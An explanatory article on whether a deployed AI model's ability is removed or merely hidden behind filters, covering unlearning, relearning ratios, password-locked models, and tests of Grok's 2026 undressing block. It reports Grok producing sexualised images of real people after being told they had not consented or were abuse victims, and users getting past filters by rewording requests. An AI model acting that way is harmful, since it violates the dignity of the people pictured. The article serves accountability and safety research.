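# Can a Deployed AI Model Be Stopped from Generating One Kind of Content, or Is the Ability Only Hidden?

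## What it means to disable a capability

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures and video on request, and the companies that run them try to stop them from producing some kinds of content, such as help with building weapons or sexual pictures of real people who never agreed to them. When a system produces such content anyway, its maker often announces that it has disabled the function, as xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, did in January 2026 for pictures that undress real people. The company may have removed the ability from the AI model inside the system, or it may have left the model unchanged and put a barrier between it and its users.

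A user whose request is refused cannot tell whether the model has lost the ability to generate the content or a barrier is hiding that ability. The difference shows when somebody finds a wording that the barrier misses, or when the company puts the same model into a second app without the barrier.

### How an image generator works

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to clean up noisy ones. Later systems built on the version of the method introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

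Training needs a very large stock of pictures with captions. The training program takes one picture, picks a step number t, and mixes in random noise, like the speckle on an untuned television. At a low t the noise is slight, and at the highest t nothing recognisable remains. The model, a neural network, receives the noisy picture x, the caption c and the step t, and has to predict the noise. Its prediction is written ε(x, c, t). The program compares the prediction with the noise it really added, takes the squared difference as the error, and shifts the model's weights a little in the direction that makes the error smaller. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. (Ho, Jain and Abbeel worked without captions. The text-to-image systems that followed added c.)

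A network learns about pictures by learning to predict the noise added to them. The mixing rule is x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · noise, where x₀ is the clean picture and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, a is 0.25, and the random number is −0.4. The noisy pixel is then 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 × 0.4, or about 0.05. A network that correctly predicts −0.4 has in effect recovered the 0.8. It can't do this from the 0.05 alone, so it has to use the surrounding pixels, the caption and what it has learned about how such pictures usually look.

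To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise at the highest step. It computes ε(x, c, t), subtracts part of the predicted noise, and feeds the slightly cleaner picture back in at the next lower step. The *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) presents this procedure as a short loop. The program does not look up a stored picture, and the user's words affect the result only through c. For the same noisy x, the prompt "a church" gives a different prediction from an empty prompt, and this difference moves the picture towards a church. Many systems amplify the difference so that the result follows the prompt more closely.

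Editing an uploaded photo uses the same process. One method adds noise to the photo up to a middle step, then removes it under a new prompt, which keeps the broad shapes but changes the details. Another method, inpainting, regenerates a marked region and leaves the rest of the photo alone; *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) surveys its use on medical images. Some models also take the photo as an extra input alongside the prompt. In all of these methods, the model generates the new pixels from what it learned on other pictures. An edit that shows a clothed person naked therefore reveals nothing about that person's body, because the model has made up a plausible one to fit the face, pose and light. The model has no separate undressing feature that an engineer could delete, since the same function ε also replaces a coat with a raincoat.

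Not every image generator works by removing noise. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) introduced Aurora, which builds an image by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text or picture. xAI has since released newer image models. The method of generation makes little difference to the question of whether an ability is gone, and much of the best evidence comes from models that produce only text.

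### The model, the system and the ways in

The weights are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model without the company's safeguards, except those trained into the weights. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file and alter it. Most commercial models stay on the company's servers, inside a system that may add hidden instructions to each request, check inputs and outputs, and limit some functions to paying accounts. Users may reach the system through an app, a website, a bot that replies to posts, or a programming interface for other companies' software. Several of these access points can lead to the same model, but each has its own checks, so a block at one may be missing at another.

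A company can place a block at four points along the way from the training material to the user's screen:

- Training data → data filtering takes the material out before the model learns from it.
- Model → a trained refusal is a learned habit of declining certain requests. Unlearning alters the weights of a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills, and concept erasure does the same to an image generator for a subject, a style or nudity.
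- Request → a prompt filter checks the user's words, and any uploaded picture, before the model answers.
- Output → an output classifier, which is a separate model, inspects the finished text or picture and can withhold it.

A prompt filter or an output classifier does not change the model's weights, so it cannot remove an ability from the model, however well it works. Changing the weights may remove the ability, but does not always do so. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, classifies methods by what their designers intend. Removal methods change the weights. Suppression methods aim only to keep the material from appearing, and can act on the input, the model's internal state or the output. The survey treats suppression as the more practical aim, because thorough removal is hard to scale, may harm the rest of the model and comes with no firm guarantee. Researchers have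 to measure whether a method intended to remove an ability has done so.

### Capability and habit

A model's capability is what it can produce given some input, or after a small change to the model, even if it normally doesn't. Its habitual behaviour is what ordinary users see. Training a model to refuse changes this behaviour, sometimes very thoroughly, but may leave the capability intact. One clear success is therefore enough to show that a model can do something, while even a thousand refusals show only that those particular requests didn't elicit it.

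A model counts as having a capability only if it succeeds far more often than chance would allow. A program that colours pixels at random could in principle output any picture, including a portrait, but that does not mean it can draw portraits. The content must also come from the model. If a user uploads a nude photograph and asks for a sharper copy, getting one back does not show that the model can compose a nude image itself.

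The phrase "some small change" is harder to define. With enough further training, a large enough network can learn to produce nearly anything, so if every change counted, every such model would have nearly every capability. Liu and Zhang (2025) argue in *Erased or Dormant?* that concept erasure typically stops a chosen list of prompts from producing the unwanted pictures, but doesn't ensure that other prompts or slightly different weights won't produce them. On their account, a concept that comes back after a minor adjustment was never removed. That test still depends on how small an adjustment must be to count as minor.

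### A yardstick for removal

Research on unlearning has a practical answer, which is to measure how fast the ability returns under fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. It costs far less than training from nothing, because the weights already encode a great deal, and it can either teach a model something new or bring back something the model had stopped showing. The end result may look the same in both cases. The cost usually differs, and the comparison gives a ratio:

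cost of restoring the ability to the altered model ÷ cost of teaching it to a comparable model that never had it

A ratio near 1 means that the ability was removed, since the altered model relearns it no more easily than a model that never had it. If the ratio is near 0, the ability was only obscured. It stayed in the weights, and restoring it takes far less training than teaching it from scratch.

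As a hypothetical example, suppose a company wants its image generator to stop drawing a certain cartoon fox. A sister model that never saw the fox needs 10 hours of fine-tuning to draw it well. If the altered model needs only half an hour, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05, and the company has obscured the fox. If it needs 9 hours, the ratio is 0.9, and the fox was, for practical purposes, removed. If computing time costs 2 dollars an hour, bringing back even the removed fox costs 18 dollars. The ratio measures what was left in the weights, while the recovery cost, counted in attempts, hours, data or computing, measures how hard it is to bring the ability back.

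The ratio has a direct forerunner in the "Anamnesis Index" of Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022). In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, they made small image classifiers forget a category of pictures and then retrained them on it. The index is the number of training batches the altered model needs to come within a set margin of its old accuracy, divided by the number needed by a model trained without the category. On one standard set of photographs, two unlearning methods left accuracies of 5 percent and 0 on the forgotten category. An ordinary accuracy test would have rated the methods about equal, but their indices were 0.11 and 0.81.

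In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles, and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. A model that had never read about biology or neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry took 350 steps. A model that had gone through an established unlearning method took 50, a ratio of about 0.14. Shilov and colleagues' own method steers biology into a reserved part of the weights during training and sets that part to zero afterwards. A model trained this way took 350 steps, a ratio of 1. Both methods alter the weights, so the relearning test is needed to tell their effects apart.

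The comparison model should have made about as much general progress as the model being tested, because general training reduces the data needed to learn any particular skill. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without the training signal for getting out of check. Once they restored the signal, the most advanced of these models reached the required level with less than 1 percent of the data that a blank network needed, or 3.1 to 7.5 percent counting warm-up steps. Compared with a blank network, a model that was never taught the skill would therefore seem to have the skill hidden inside it. Among models with equal general progress, the never-taught ones needed 5 to 20 times as much data as those that had learned the skill and lost it. Relearning after the tested removal methods thus took 0.05 to 0.2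 times as much data as learning for the first time.

The same experiments give an even clearer sign that the skill was obscured. Marosi and Antal resumed ordinary training on models that had unlearned the skill, still leaving out the check lessons. Within 12 steps, these models put 81 to 91 percent of the relevant probability on legal escapes rather than on moves that left the king in danger, while models that had never been taught the skill barely changed. Since nothing in those 12 steps taught the skill, it must have been in the weights already.

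The ratio can also mislead. It becomes unstable when the comparison model learns very quickly, which is why Chundawat and colleagues report values above 200. They also report an index of exactly 1 for a classifier that still recognised the digit it was supposed to forget in 90 percent of cases, better than before the treatment. Presumably both models hit the target within the smallest interval counted. Values above 1 can also be accurate, though. *DETER* (2026) describes language models that were harder to teach medicine after suppression during their original training than models whose makers had only filtered out the medical text.

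There is no sharp line between obscuring an ability and removing it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and were then trained further without some of its rules. They soon stopped producing the missing rules but could relearn most of them much faster than a fresh network could learn them. After a long stretch of further training, most of that advantage had gone. An intermediate ratio, such as 0.5, is therefore best reported as a number, without labelling the ability obscured or removed. Any measured ratio is also provisional, because its numerator depends on the easiest way anyone has tried so far to restore the ability, and someone may find an easier one. This makes it much easier to show that an ability was obscured than that it was removed.

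*Position* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely for language models, and reserves it for methods that produce a model at least approximately matching one retrained without the material. If the retrained model would lack some ability, a properly unlearned model must lack it too. A relearning ratio near 1 is one sign of such a match, but it does not prove that the two models are alike in every other way.

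### Three test cases

A model that never saw the material scores 1 by construction, because it is its own comparison model. That seems right, but a model can sometimes do something it has never seen. Marosi and Antal also trained chess models on games in which no check ever occurs. Faced with a first check, these models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for fully trained models. They were much less reliable, however, at telling legal from illegal moves. If a never-taught model can already produce the content, neither it nor the model being tested needs further training, so the ratio is zero divided by zero and has no value. We therefore need to check first whether the model can produce the content, and use the ratio only if it apparently cannot.

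The next case is a model that refuses every request of a certain kind unless the request contains a secret password. Researchers have built such models on purpose to test how well fine-tuning reveals hidden skills. The model's habit is to refuse every time, but the capability is fully intact because some input does produce the content. A password of 12 random lower-case letters has about 95 million billion possibilities, so a stranger trying a thousand a second would need some three million years to try them all. A test made of ordinary requests would never find the skill. By the yardstick, the skill is still obscured if a short fine-tuning run can bring it out without the password.

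In the last case, an output classifier blocks certain pictures from an unaltered model until an engineer switches the classifier off. The pictures then appear at once, although no weights have changed. The model had the capability all along, and restoring access to it took one changed setting. While the classifier worked, it was fair to call the capability disabled in the system as a whole, but not in the model itself.

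### Who is trying to get it back

An engineer can switch a disabled capability back on but a user can't, so how hard it is to recover depends on who is trying. Someone who can only type and upload pictures has to rely on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a system to produce what its blocks should stop. A customer with fine-tuning access can send training examples to the company and use the altered copy of the model, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Someone who holds the weights can retrain them and run the result without going through a company.

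| | Can only type | Can fine-tune | Holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model never saw the material | Gets nothing, unless the rest of the training supplied the ability | Has to teach it at full cost | Has to teach it at full cost |
| Model needs a secret password | Has to find the password or some other input that works | May bring it out with little training | May bring it out with little training, unobserved |
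| Unaltered model behind a filter | Has to get past the filter | Has to get past the filter, if the company keeps it in front of the altered copy | Meets no filter |

The ratio is of limited use when a person can only type to the model. Typing does not change the weights, and a comparison model that lacks the ability may never produce the content, however long the conversation. The more useful measure here is how many attempts, how many hours and how much skill it takes to recover the ability. An ability can count as thoroughly obscured by the ratio and still be out of reach for nearly everyone who uses the app.

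Fine-tuning access is an intermediate case. The company can inspect the examples a customer sends and keep running its output classifier on the altered copy, so the protection depends largely on how carefully it does both. It can do neither once other people have the weights, and any block it develops later will not reach copies they have already downloaded. Liu and Zhang restored an erased object to an open-weight image generator in under seven minutes on a single graphics card. They had no model that had never learned the object, so they could not compare this with the time needed to learn it from scratch.

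## The block on undressing in Grok and the tests of it

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, offers Grok on the social network X, which Musk also controls, and through a separate app and website. On X, a Grok account replies publicly to users' posts, a chat window gives private answers, and an "Edit image" button lets users alter pictures already on the site. xAI gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). By the end of that month, people were routinely asking the public account to undress women in photographs.

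On 14 January 2026, X announced that Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. xAI made a much broader claim in March, when its lawyers told a Dutch court that Grok no longer permitted any non-consensual intimate imagery. Reporters and campaigners tested both claims. Their tests confirmed that the public account had changed but contradicted the broader claim.

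### Three million images in eleven days

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65 percent) as sexualised. The same share of all 4.6 million images is roughly 3 million, or about 270,000 a day.

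With a sample that large, the sampling error is small. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000), or about a third of a percentage point, which gives a 95 percent margin of about 30,000 images either way. The classification is a bigger source of doubt, because software did part of the sorting and people disagree about which beach pictures are sexualised. "Sexualised images" is also a wider category than pictures of real people undressed without their consent, so the 3 million figure is not a count of victims.

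The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gave a separate, lower estimate. The newspaper found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41 percent of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. This figure excludes men and children, and the newspaper called it conservative, so the two estimates are compatible.

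Both counts cover only images on X and leave out what people made privately in the app or on the website. WIRED reported on 7 January that users there were generating sexual material far more graphic than anything the public account posted. A fall in such images on X would therefore be weak evidence of a fall at the other access points.

### What xAI restricted, and what it left open

The company tightened access in four steps.

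| Date in 2026 | Change | Kind of restriction | Still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | The public account makes pictures only for paying subscribers | Paywall at one access point | The edit button on X, the app and the website, all free |
| 14 January | The public account stops editing real people into revealing clothing, whoever asks; X also promises to block such pictures wherever they are illegal | Content rule at one access point, plus a geoblock | The chat window on X, the app and the website |
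| 20 January | xAI adds safeguards that its lawyers later call stringent | Content safeguards | Chatbot edits in late January; video from an uploaded photo on 9 March |
| By 19 March | The image feature in the app and on the website becomes a paid one | Paywall | Everything the content rules miss, for anyone who pays |

The first step blocked very little. Tech Brew (2026) reported on the same day that easy workarounds still let any X user generate images, and The Star reported that people without a subscription could still make undressed images of others. Even a paywall at every access point would have left the model and its content rules unchanged, so someone determined to make such a picture would only have needed to buy a subscription. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that a month's subscription "is not a robust solution". A paywall may well deter casual users,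 and a payment makes an abuser easier to trace. But Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes two restrictions on images of real people that X announced on 14 January. The first banned editing real people into revealing clothing through Grok's X account, for paying and non-paying users in every country. The second was a geoblock, a restriction based on where the user appears to be. Grok would refuse to generate real people in bikinis and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal, but X did not name those places. X also said it would limit image generation and editing through Grok on X more broadly to subscribers, but a Sherwood News reporter without a subscription could still edit an image there while writing the story. The announcement did not address the standalone Grok app, which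 was then fifth among free apps in Apple's store.

A geoblock is evidence, even before anyone tests the model, that the ability still exists somewhere in the company's systems, because Grok accepts a request from one country that it refuses from another. Quartz made the same point, writing that the announcement implied that the capability was there and that the constraint varied with the laws that applied to the user's internet address. xAI could in theory run a separately altered model for each legal region, but checking the address would take much less work.

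The technology site The Verge tested the new restrictions and found that they depended heavily on wording, according to Quartz. Requests in the most obvious terms might be refused, but some requests for much the same picture in different terms went through. A block behaves this way when it responds to the wording of the request, whether it is a separate prompt filter or a refusal the model has learned too narrowly. The model could still make the picture once a request got past the block.

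In a second test by The Verge, a reporter uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothing. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok did so for free in the app, in the chat window on X and on the website, where he did not even need an account. Engadget said only that Grok had "maybe" stopped undressing women. If it had, the system was probably detecting certain requests or pictures and blocking them, because replacing a shirt with skin is much the same task whoever is wearing the shirt. Someone could aim concept erasure at women's bodies alone, but a check designed with women in mind is the simpler explanation.

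On 26 January CBS News reported that verified X users, and anyone using Grok's app or website, could still digitally undress people without their consent. By then some governments had already restored access to Grok, relying on the company's assurances. Malaysia suspended Grok on 11 January and restored access on 23 January, after X said it had added safety measures. The Philippines had lifted its ban on 21 January.

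### The Reuters test

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, ran a larger test, which the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports in full. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked the Grok chatbot to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They made up scenarios in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit, and in some cases was shy, unhappy about their body or a victim of abuse.

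The first round ran from 14 to 16 January, just as X announced its new rule. Grok produced the sexualised image for 45 of 55 requests, or 82 percent. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. One reporter in London told Grok that the colleague in the photograph had been abused as a child, and later that he had seen the pictures and was crying, but Grok kept making them.

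These warnings made the test easy. In ordinary use, a filter often has no evidence of whether the person in a photograph has consented. Here the user had explicitly stated that the person had not, so a check of the text alone could have stopped the request.

The second round, on 27 and 28 January, came a week after the date xAI's lawyers later gave for the company's stringent safeguards. Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67 percent, so the ability was far from disabled. The rate was lower than in the first round, but with so few requests this is weak evidence that anything had changed. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rate were the same in both rounds. The requests may also have differed in difficulty. X and xAI did not tell Reuters what, if anything, they had changed between the rounds, and xAI repeatedly answered the agency's questions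 with "Legacy Media Lies".

Across both rounds, 24 requests did not produce the picture, and Reuters could not always establish why. Grok replied in only seven cases that the request was inappropriate. Sometimes it gave no answer, returned a generic error message, or produced a picture of somebody else, apparently a person who does not exist. For most of the failures, nobody outside the company can tell whether a safeguard worked or something broke. An error message might come from an output classifier withholding a finished picture or from an overloaded server. The pictures of invented people more strongly suggest a safeguard, because they fit a rule that protects real people and allows imaginary ones, but Reuters could not confirm this.

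The reporters put identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. The refusals suggest that such plain requests can be caught. They don't show that the rival models lack the ability to fulfill them, since a block in front of a capable model would look the same.

The test has two limits as a check on xAI's claims. The reporters never asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce either unprompted, so the results cover only revealing clothes and sexualised poses and don't show how Grok would have handled a request for a nude. The reporters also tested the chatbot, whereas X had made its worldwide promise about Grok's public account. They found that the public account had improved and was no longer producing as many sexualised images. The test also raises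 doubts about the geoblock, because at least one of the successful series came from London, and a British lawyer told Reuters that people who create non-consensual sexualised images can face prosecution in Britain. However, X had never said that the geoblock covered Britain.

On 23 January, 35 US state attorneys general wrote to xAI. The North Carolina Department of Justice, announcing the letter, said that the company's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images. The attorneys general still wanted to know how xAI would ensure that Grok was "no longer capable" of producing non-consensual ones. A drop in the number of images on X cannot show that Grok has lost that capability.

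### The Amsterdam ruling

A court in Amsterdam had to decide almost exactly this question. On 4 February, Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online sexual abuse, sent xAI and X a formal notice to stop offering the undressing function. Offlimits and the victim support fund Fonds Slachtofferhulp then took the companies to court because they thought regulators were moving too slowly. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the case.

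The companies replied to Offlimits in writing on 9 March and categorically denied that Grok could still generate such content. The same day, Offlimits uploaded a single photograph of a real person, and Grok returned a video of that person in a sexualised context without checking for consent. At the hearing three days later, xAI's lawyers pointed to the safeguards of 20 January and repeated the denial.

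In its judgment of 26 March, the court had to decide whether there was reasonable doubt about the companies' claim that they had made this content impossible to generate. It found that the video was enough to create that doubt. A single counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility, so the court did not need to know how often such attempts succeed. One video would have been very weak evidence against a claim that Grok rarely produces such material.

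The court also found a contradiction in xAI's defence on child sexual abuse material. The company argued that Grok could no longer generate it, but also that nobody could technically give a 100 percent guarantee. The second argument is reasonable, since Grok accepts any wording and any picture and xAI cannot test every input. But for the same reason, xAI cannot assert that Grok is no longer able to generate the material. It can say that failures are rare only if it measures how often they happen.

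The court ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual imagery of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and to stop producing or distributing child sexual abuse material as Dutch law defines it. X's European company may not offer Grok on the platform while either violation continues. For X Corp, the American parent, the ban depends only on the undressing violation, because the court found it lacked jurisdiction over part of the remaining claims. Each defendant faces a penalty of €100,000 per day of non-compliance, with a cap of €10 million according to Offlimits (2026). xAI also had ten working days to explain to Offlimits in writing how it had complied.

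xAI had argued that responsibility lay with the users who write the requests. The court disagreed, on the ground that xAI designs and operates the image generator and controls what it offers, and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful pictures. On the same day the European Parliament voted to seek an explicit ban on nudifier systems in the EU's AI Act.

The order formally protects only residents of the Netherlands, but blocking the function for users there would not satisfy it, because someone in another country can upload a photograph of a Dutch resident. Grok does not check where the people in photographs live. Offlimits therefore reads the ruling as a worldwide ban on the function. There are no prominent reports of an appeal or a paid penalty, though either could have happened without much coverage.

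### From the spring to December 2026

A week before the judgment, xAI had finished putting its image feature behind a paywall in the app and on the website, as well as on X. That removed the free routes The Verge had used in its test, so the content rules now had to stop only paying users.

On 11 June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced that an investigation had found Grok broke Canadian privacy law through its image generation. This legal finding concerns the company's past conduct and includes no new measurement of what Grok would still produce. On the same day WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. Hosting and generating call for different remedies, since a picture from January can stay online however well the generator's new safeguards work. But according to the reporting in June, people were also still using Grok to make such pictures.

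The dispute then moved largely to American courts. xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI-generated fake nudes as unconstitutional, and a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). On 23 November Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by US states over the pictures, both accusing Musk's companies of misleading the public about Grok's safety (Stanciuc, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, 2026). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said, "Time and again, xAI and X told consumers they were being protected from abuses," and called these assurances false.

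Virginia's complaint mainly alleges that X's statements in January were false, deceptive or misleading because people could still make the images in the app and on the website. It also alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks and that the companies were slow to respond. It quotes from the standing instructions that xAI had published for Grok, which told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. If the quotations are accurate, part of the problem came from these instructions, which xAI could change quickly without changing the model.

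No court has ruled on these allegations. OPB notes that both complaints draw heavily on investigative reporting by news outlets, so where they repeat the January findings, they don't independently confirm them. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) mentions that Virginia's investigators also ran their own tests shortly before filing and got inconsistent results. "Inconsistent" is vague, but it suggests that Grok did not refuse every time.

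X's safety team responded on the day of the lawsuits that X and Grok prohibit explicit images of real people made without their consent. It said the company had tightened its protections, but users had deliberately got around the safeguards. That may be a fair defence against blame, but it implies that the model could still produce such images, because users could not otherwise have got around the safeguards.

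### What a test from outside reveals about the weights

None of these testers had access to Grok's weights. They typed requests, uploaded photographs and looked at what came back.

A successful attempt is more informative than a failed one. The Reuters photographs showed fully clothed people, so the model must have generated the bare skin in the results. The model behind that access point therefore had the capability on those days. But each success is evidence only for its own date, because companies replace their models often and without notice, and xAI may not have been running the same weights on 9 March as in January. Repeated successes over two months make it likely that the ability survived whatever xAI did in between, though xAI could also have removed the ability from one model and then deployed another that still had it.

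Differences between access points also help show where a refusal comes from. If the same model serves both the public account on X and the app, and the account refuses an edit that the app performs, the refusal must come from something outside the weights, such as a filter or a standing instruction. The pattern in January looked very much like this, but outsiders can't confirm it because only xAI knows which model answers at which access point.

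A tester learns much less from refusals. If Reuters repeated its 98 requests today and Grok refused them all, the result would still be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent for requests of that kind. If demand returned to the level of early January, when Grok made some 270,000 sexualised images a day, 3 percent would mean about 8,000 a day.

Testers can't tell from refusals alone, however many they collect, whether a capability has been removed or only obscured. They would need to run the relearning comparison, which requires more access to Grok's image model than a reporter gets with a subscription. xAI could run the comparison itself or give an auditor the access to do so.

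Musk did, however, write publicly on the evening of 14 January, the day of the announcement, that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, but not real ones, when its adult setting was on. He added that the rules would vary by region. xAI could not have erased the model's ability to generate nudity without losing a feature it had decided to keep, so its block had to distinguish real people from imaginary ones.

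## Whether undressing can be separated from permitted image editing

A block is narrow if it stops its target, such as the undressing of real people, without changing anything else the product does. Two rates measure how narrow a block is. The miss rate is the share of target requests that still get through, and the over-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the block stops. Either rate alone can be brought to zero by refusing every request or none, so a company that claims to have disabled only undressing is claiming that both are close to zero.

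Neither number is very informative without a definition of the target content, and researchers haven't agreed on one. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists several competing terms and notes that "intimate" and "explicit" imagery differ in scope. A picture of a colleague in underwear may be intimate without being explicit, so a block aimed only at explicit pictures could let it through.

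There is a general argument that no narrow block on undressing is possible:

1. Undressing somebody in a photo takes skills that the product sells, such as changing clothes, drawing bodies and keeping a likeness.
2. The company can't delete those skills and keep the product, so the block has to tell wrongful edits from permitted ones.
3. An edit is often wrongful because the person pictured did not agree to it, and neither the photo nor the request shows whether they did.
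4. The block therefore has to go by a stand-in, something it can detect in place of consent, such as visible skin, a real face or certain words.
5. Each stand-in also occurs in permitted pictures and is missing from some harmful ones.

These steps are mostly sound, but they show only that a narrow block can't be perfect. A narrow block could still work fairly well, and the steps don't apply to broad blocks.

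### Skills the product sells

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says users can change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details. In early testing, Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found the new model much better than its predecessor at keeping people looking like themselves. This helps someone who wants a portrait in a business suit, but it would also make an undressed picture more damaging, because the victim would be easier to recognize.

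Requests to Grok show how undressing overlaps with permitted image editing. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations on X in which Grok made a picture. The conversations took place between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had announced its new rule. In 1,526 of them, or 3.05 percent, a human reviewer confirmed that the user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and that Grok had supplied it. Only 42.2 percent of these involved removing clothes or otherwise increasing nudity. Many others changed the outfit, the pose, the fabric or the cut of a garment, as a fashion retailer might want to do, and three quarters combined two or more kinds of change. Fontana and colleagues point out that a single step may look innocuous even when the result does not.

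Removing nudity from the model would therefore leave much of the abuse possible, even if erasure left related concepts undamaged. A model that had never learned to draw a naked body could still shorten a skirt. Some nude images can also be made without that ability. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 155 face-swap services, 70 percent of which allowed users to put a face into a nude image. In these swaps, the user supplies the naked body and the service only has to move a face.

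Mai and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute and MIT, consider isolating undressing as a capability an open research problem, because each operation it relies on is harmless and common in legitimate tools. The problem matters more under some laws than others. The laws in Texas and in England and Wales define an illegal image generator by the intention behind it, so they mostly don't cover general photo editors. Minnesota's law, which a federal appeals court has temporarily blocked, prohibits a service from letting users undress an identifiable person, whatever its makers intended. The maker of a general editor would therefore have to separate undressing from everything else the editor does.

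### Consent is not in the picture

Suppose a woman who models swimwear uploads a photo of herself and asks for an image of the person in it wearing a bikini. Her former partner uploads the same photo with the same request. A block that uses only the photo and the request must allow both edits or refuse both, and either result is wrong for one of them. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the inputs don't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart. The company can collect more evidence about who is asking and who is pictured, or it can refuse both requests.

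Requests sometimes indicate whether the user is the person pictured. Among the 1,526 conversations, Fontana and colleagues found 57 in which the user claimed to be that person and 1,469 in which the user referred to somebody else. A rule against sexualising anyone but the user would have caught 96 percent of the conversations, but people could learn to evade it by claiming to be the person pictured, and nobody could check whether that claim was true in the 57 conversations.

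The consent problem arises when a company wants to permit some revealing pictures and forbid others that look the same. A block on sexual imagery of children has to judge age instead, because such imagery is never consensual and some legal definitions cover children who don't exist. If a company bans nudity for everyone, the block only has to judge what is visible.

### The stand-ins on hard cases

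The table applies three simple rules to requests that a photo editor could plausibly receive.

| Request | Should it go through? | No visible skin | No edits of real people | No listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a model who has agreed in a new swimsuit, for an advertisement | Yes | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly blocks if swimwear is listed |
| Draw a breast examination for a leaflet, or a nude in the style of an old master | Yes | Wrongly blocks | Allows | Wrongly blocks if anatomy or nudity is listed |
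| Brighten the user's own beach photo | Yes | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly blocks | Allows |
| Draw a fictional adult in underwear | Depends on the company's policy | Blocks | Allows, if the system can tell that the person is fictional | Blocks if underwear is listed |
| Take the headscarf off a stranger | No | Wrongly allows | Blocks | Wrongly allows unless headscarves are listed |

Current systems detect skin better than any other feature. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave older image editors from Google and OpenAI the same nine instructions, some harmless and some not, for hundreds of pictures. Among pictures with a sexual theme, Google's Gemini made 65.2 percent of the edits when the picture was acceptable and 24.4 percent when it was not. OpenAI's model showed a similar gap for sexual pictures and almost none for hateful ones. Yang and colleagues attribute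 this to the long history of nudity detectors. A company that wants to restrict edits based on visible skin therefore has the tools to do so, but it can't use them to determine who consented to what.

Swimwear is difficult for such a rule to handle because it shows a lot of skin but is ordinary clothing. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, reports WIRED's finding that people were using both companies' chatbots to turn photos of fully clothed women into bikini pictures. A ban on swimwear edits would stop that, but it would also block legitimate edits by swimwear shops. And it would miss most of the abuse in the Delft data, since only 5.2 percent of those conversations replaced clothes with swimwear. That share may be low because X's rule in January had named bikinis and users had moved on to other clothes. Collection began a month after the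 rule, so the data can't be used to test this explanation.

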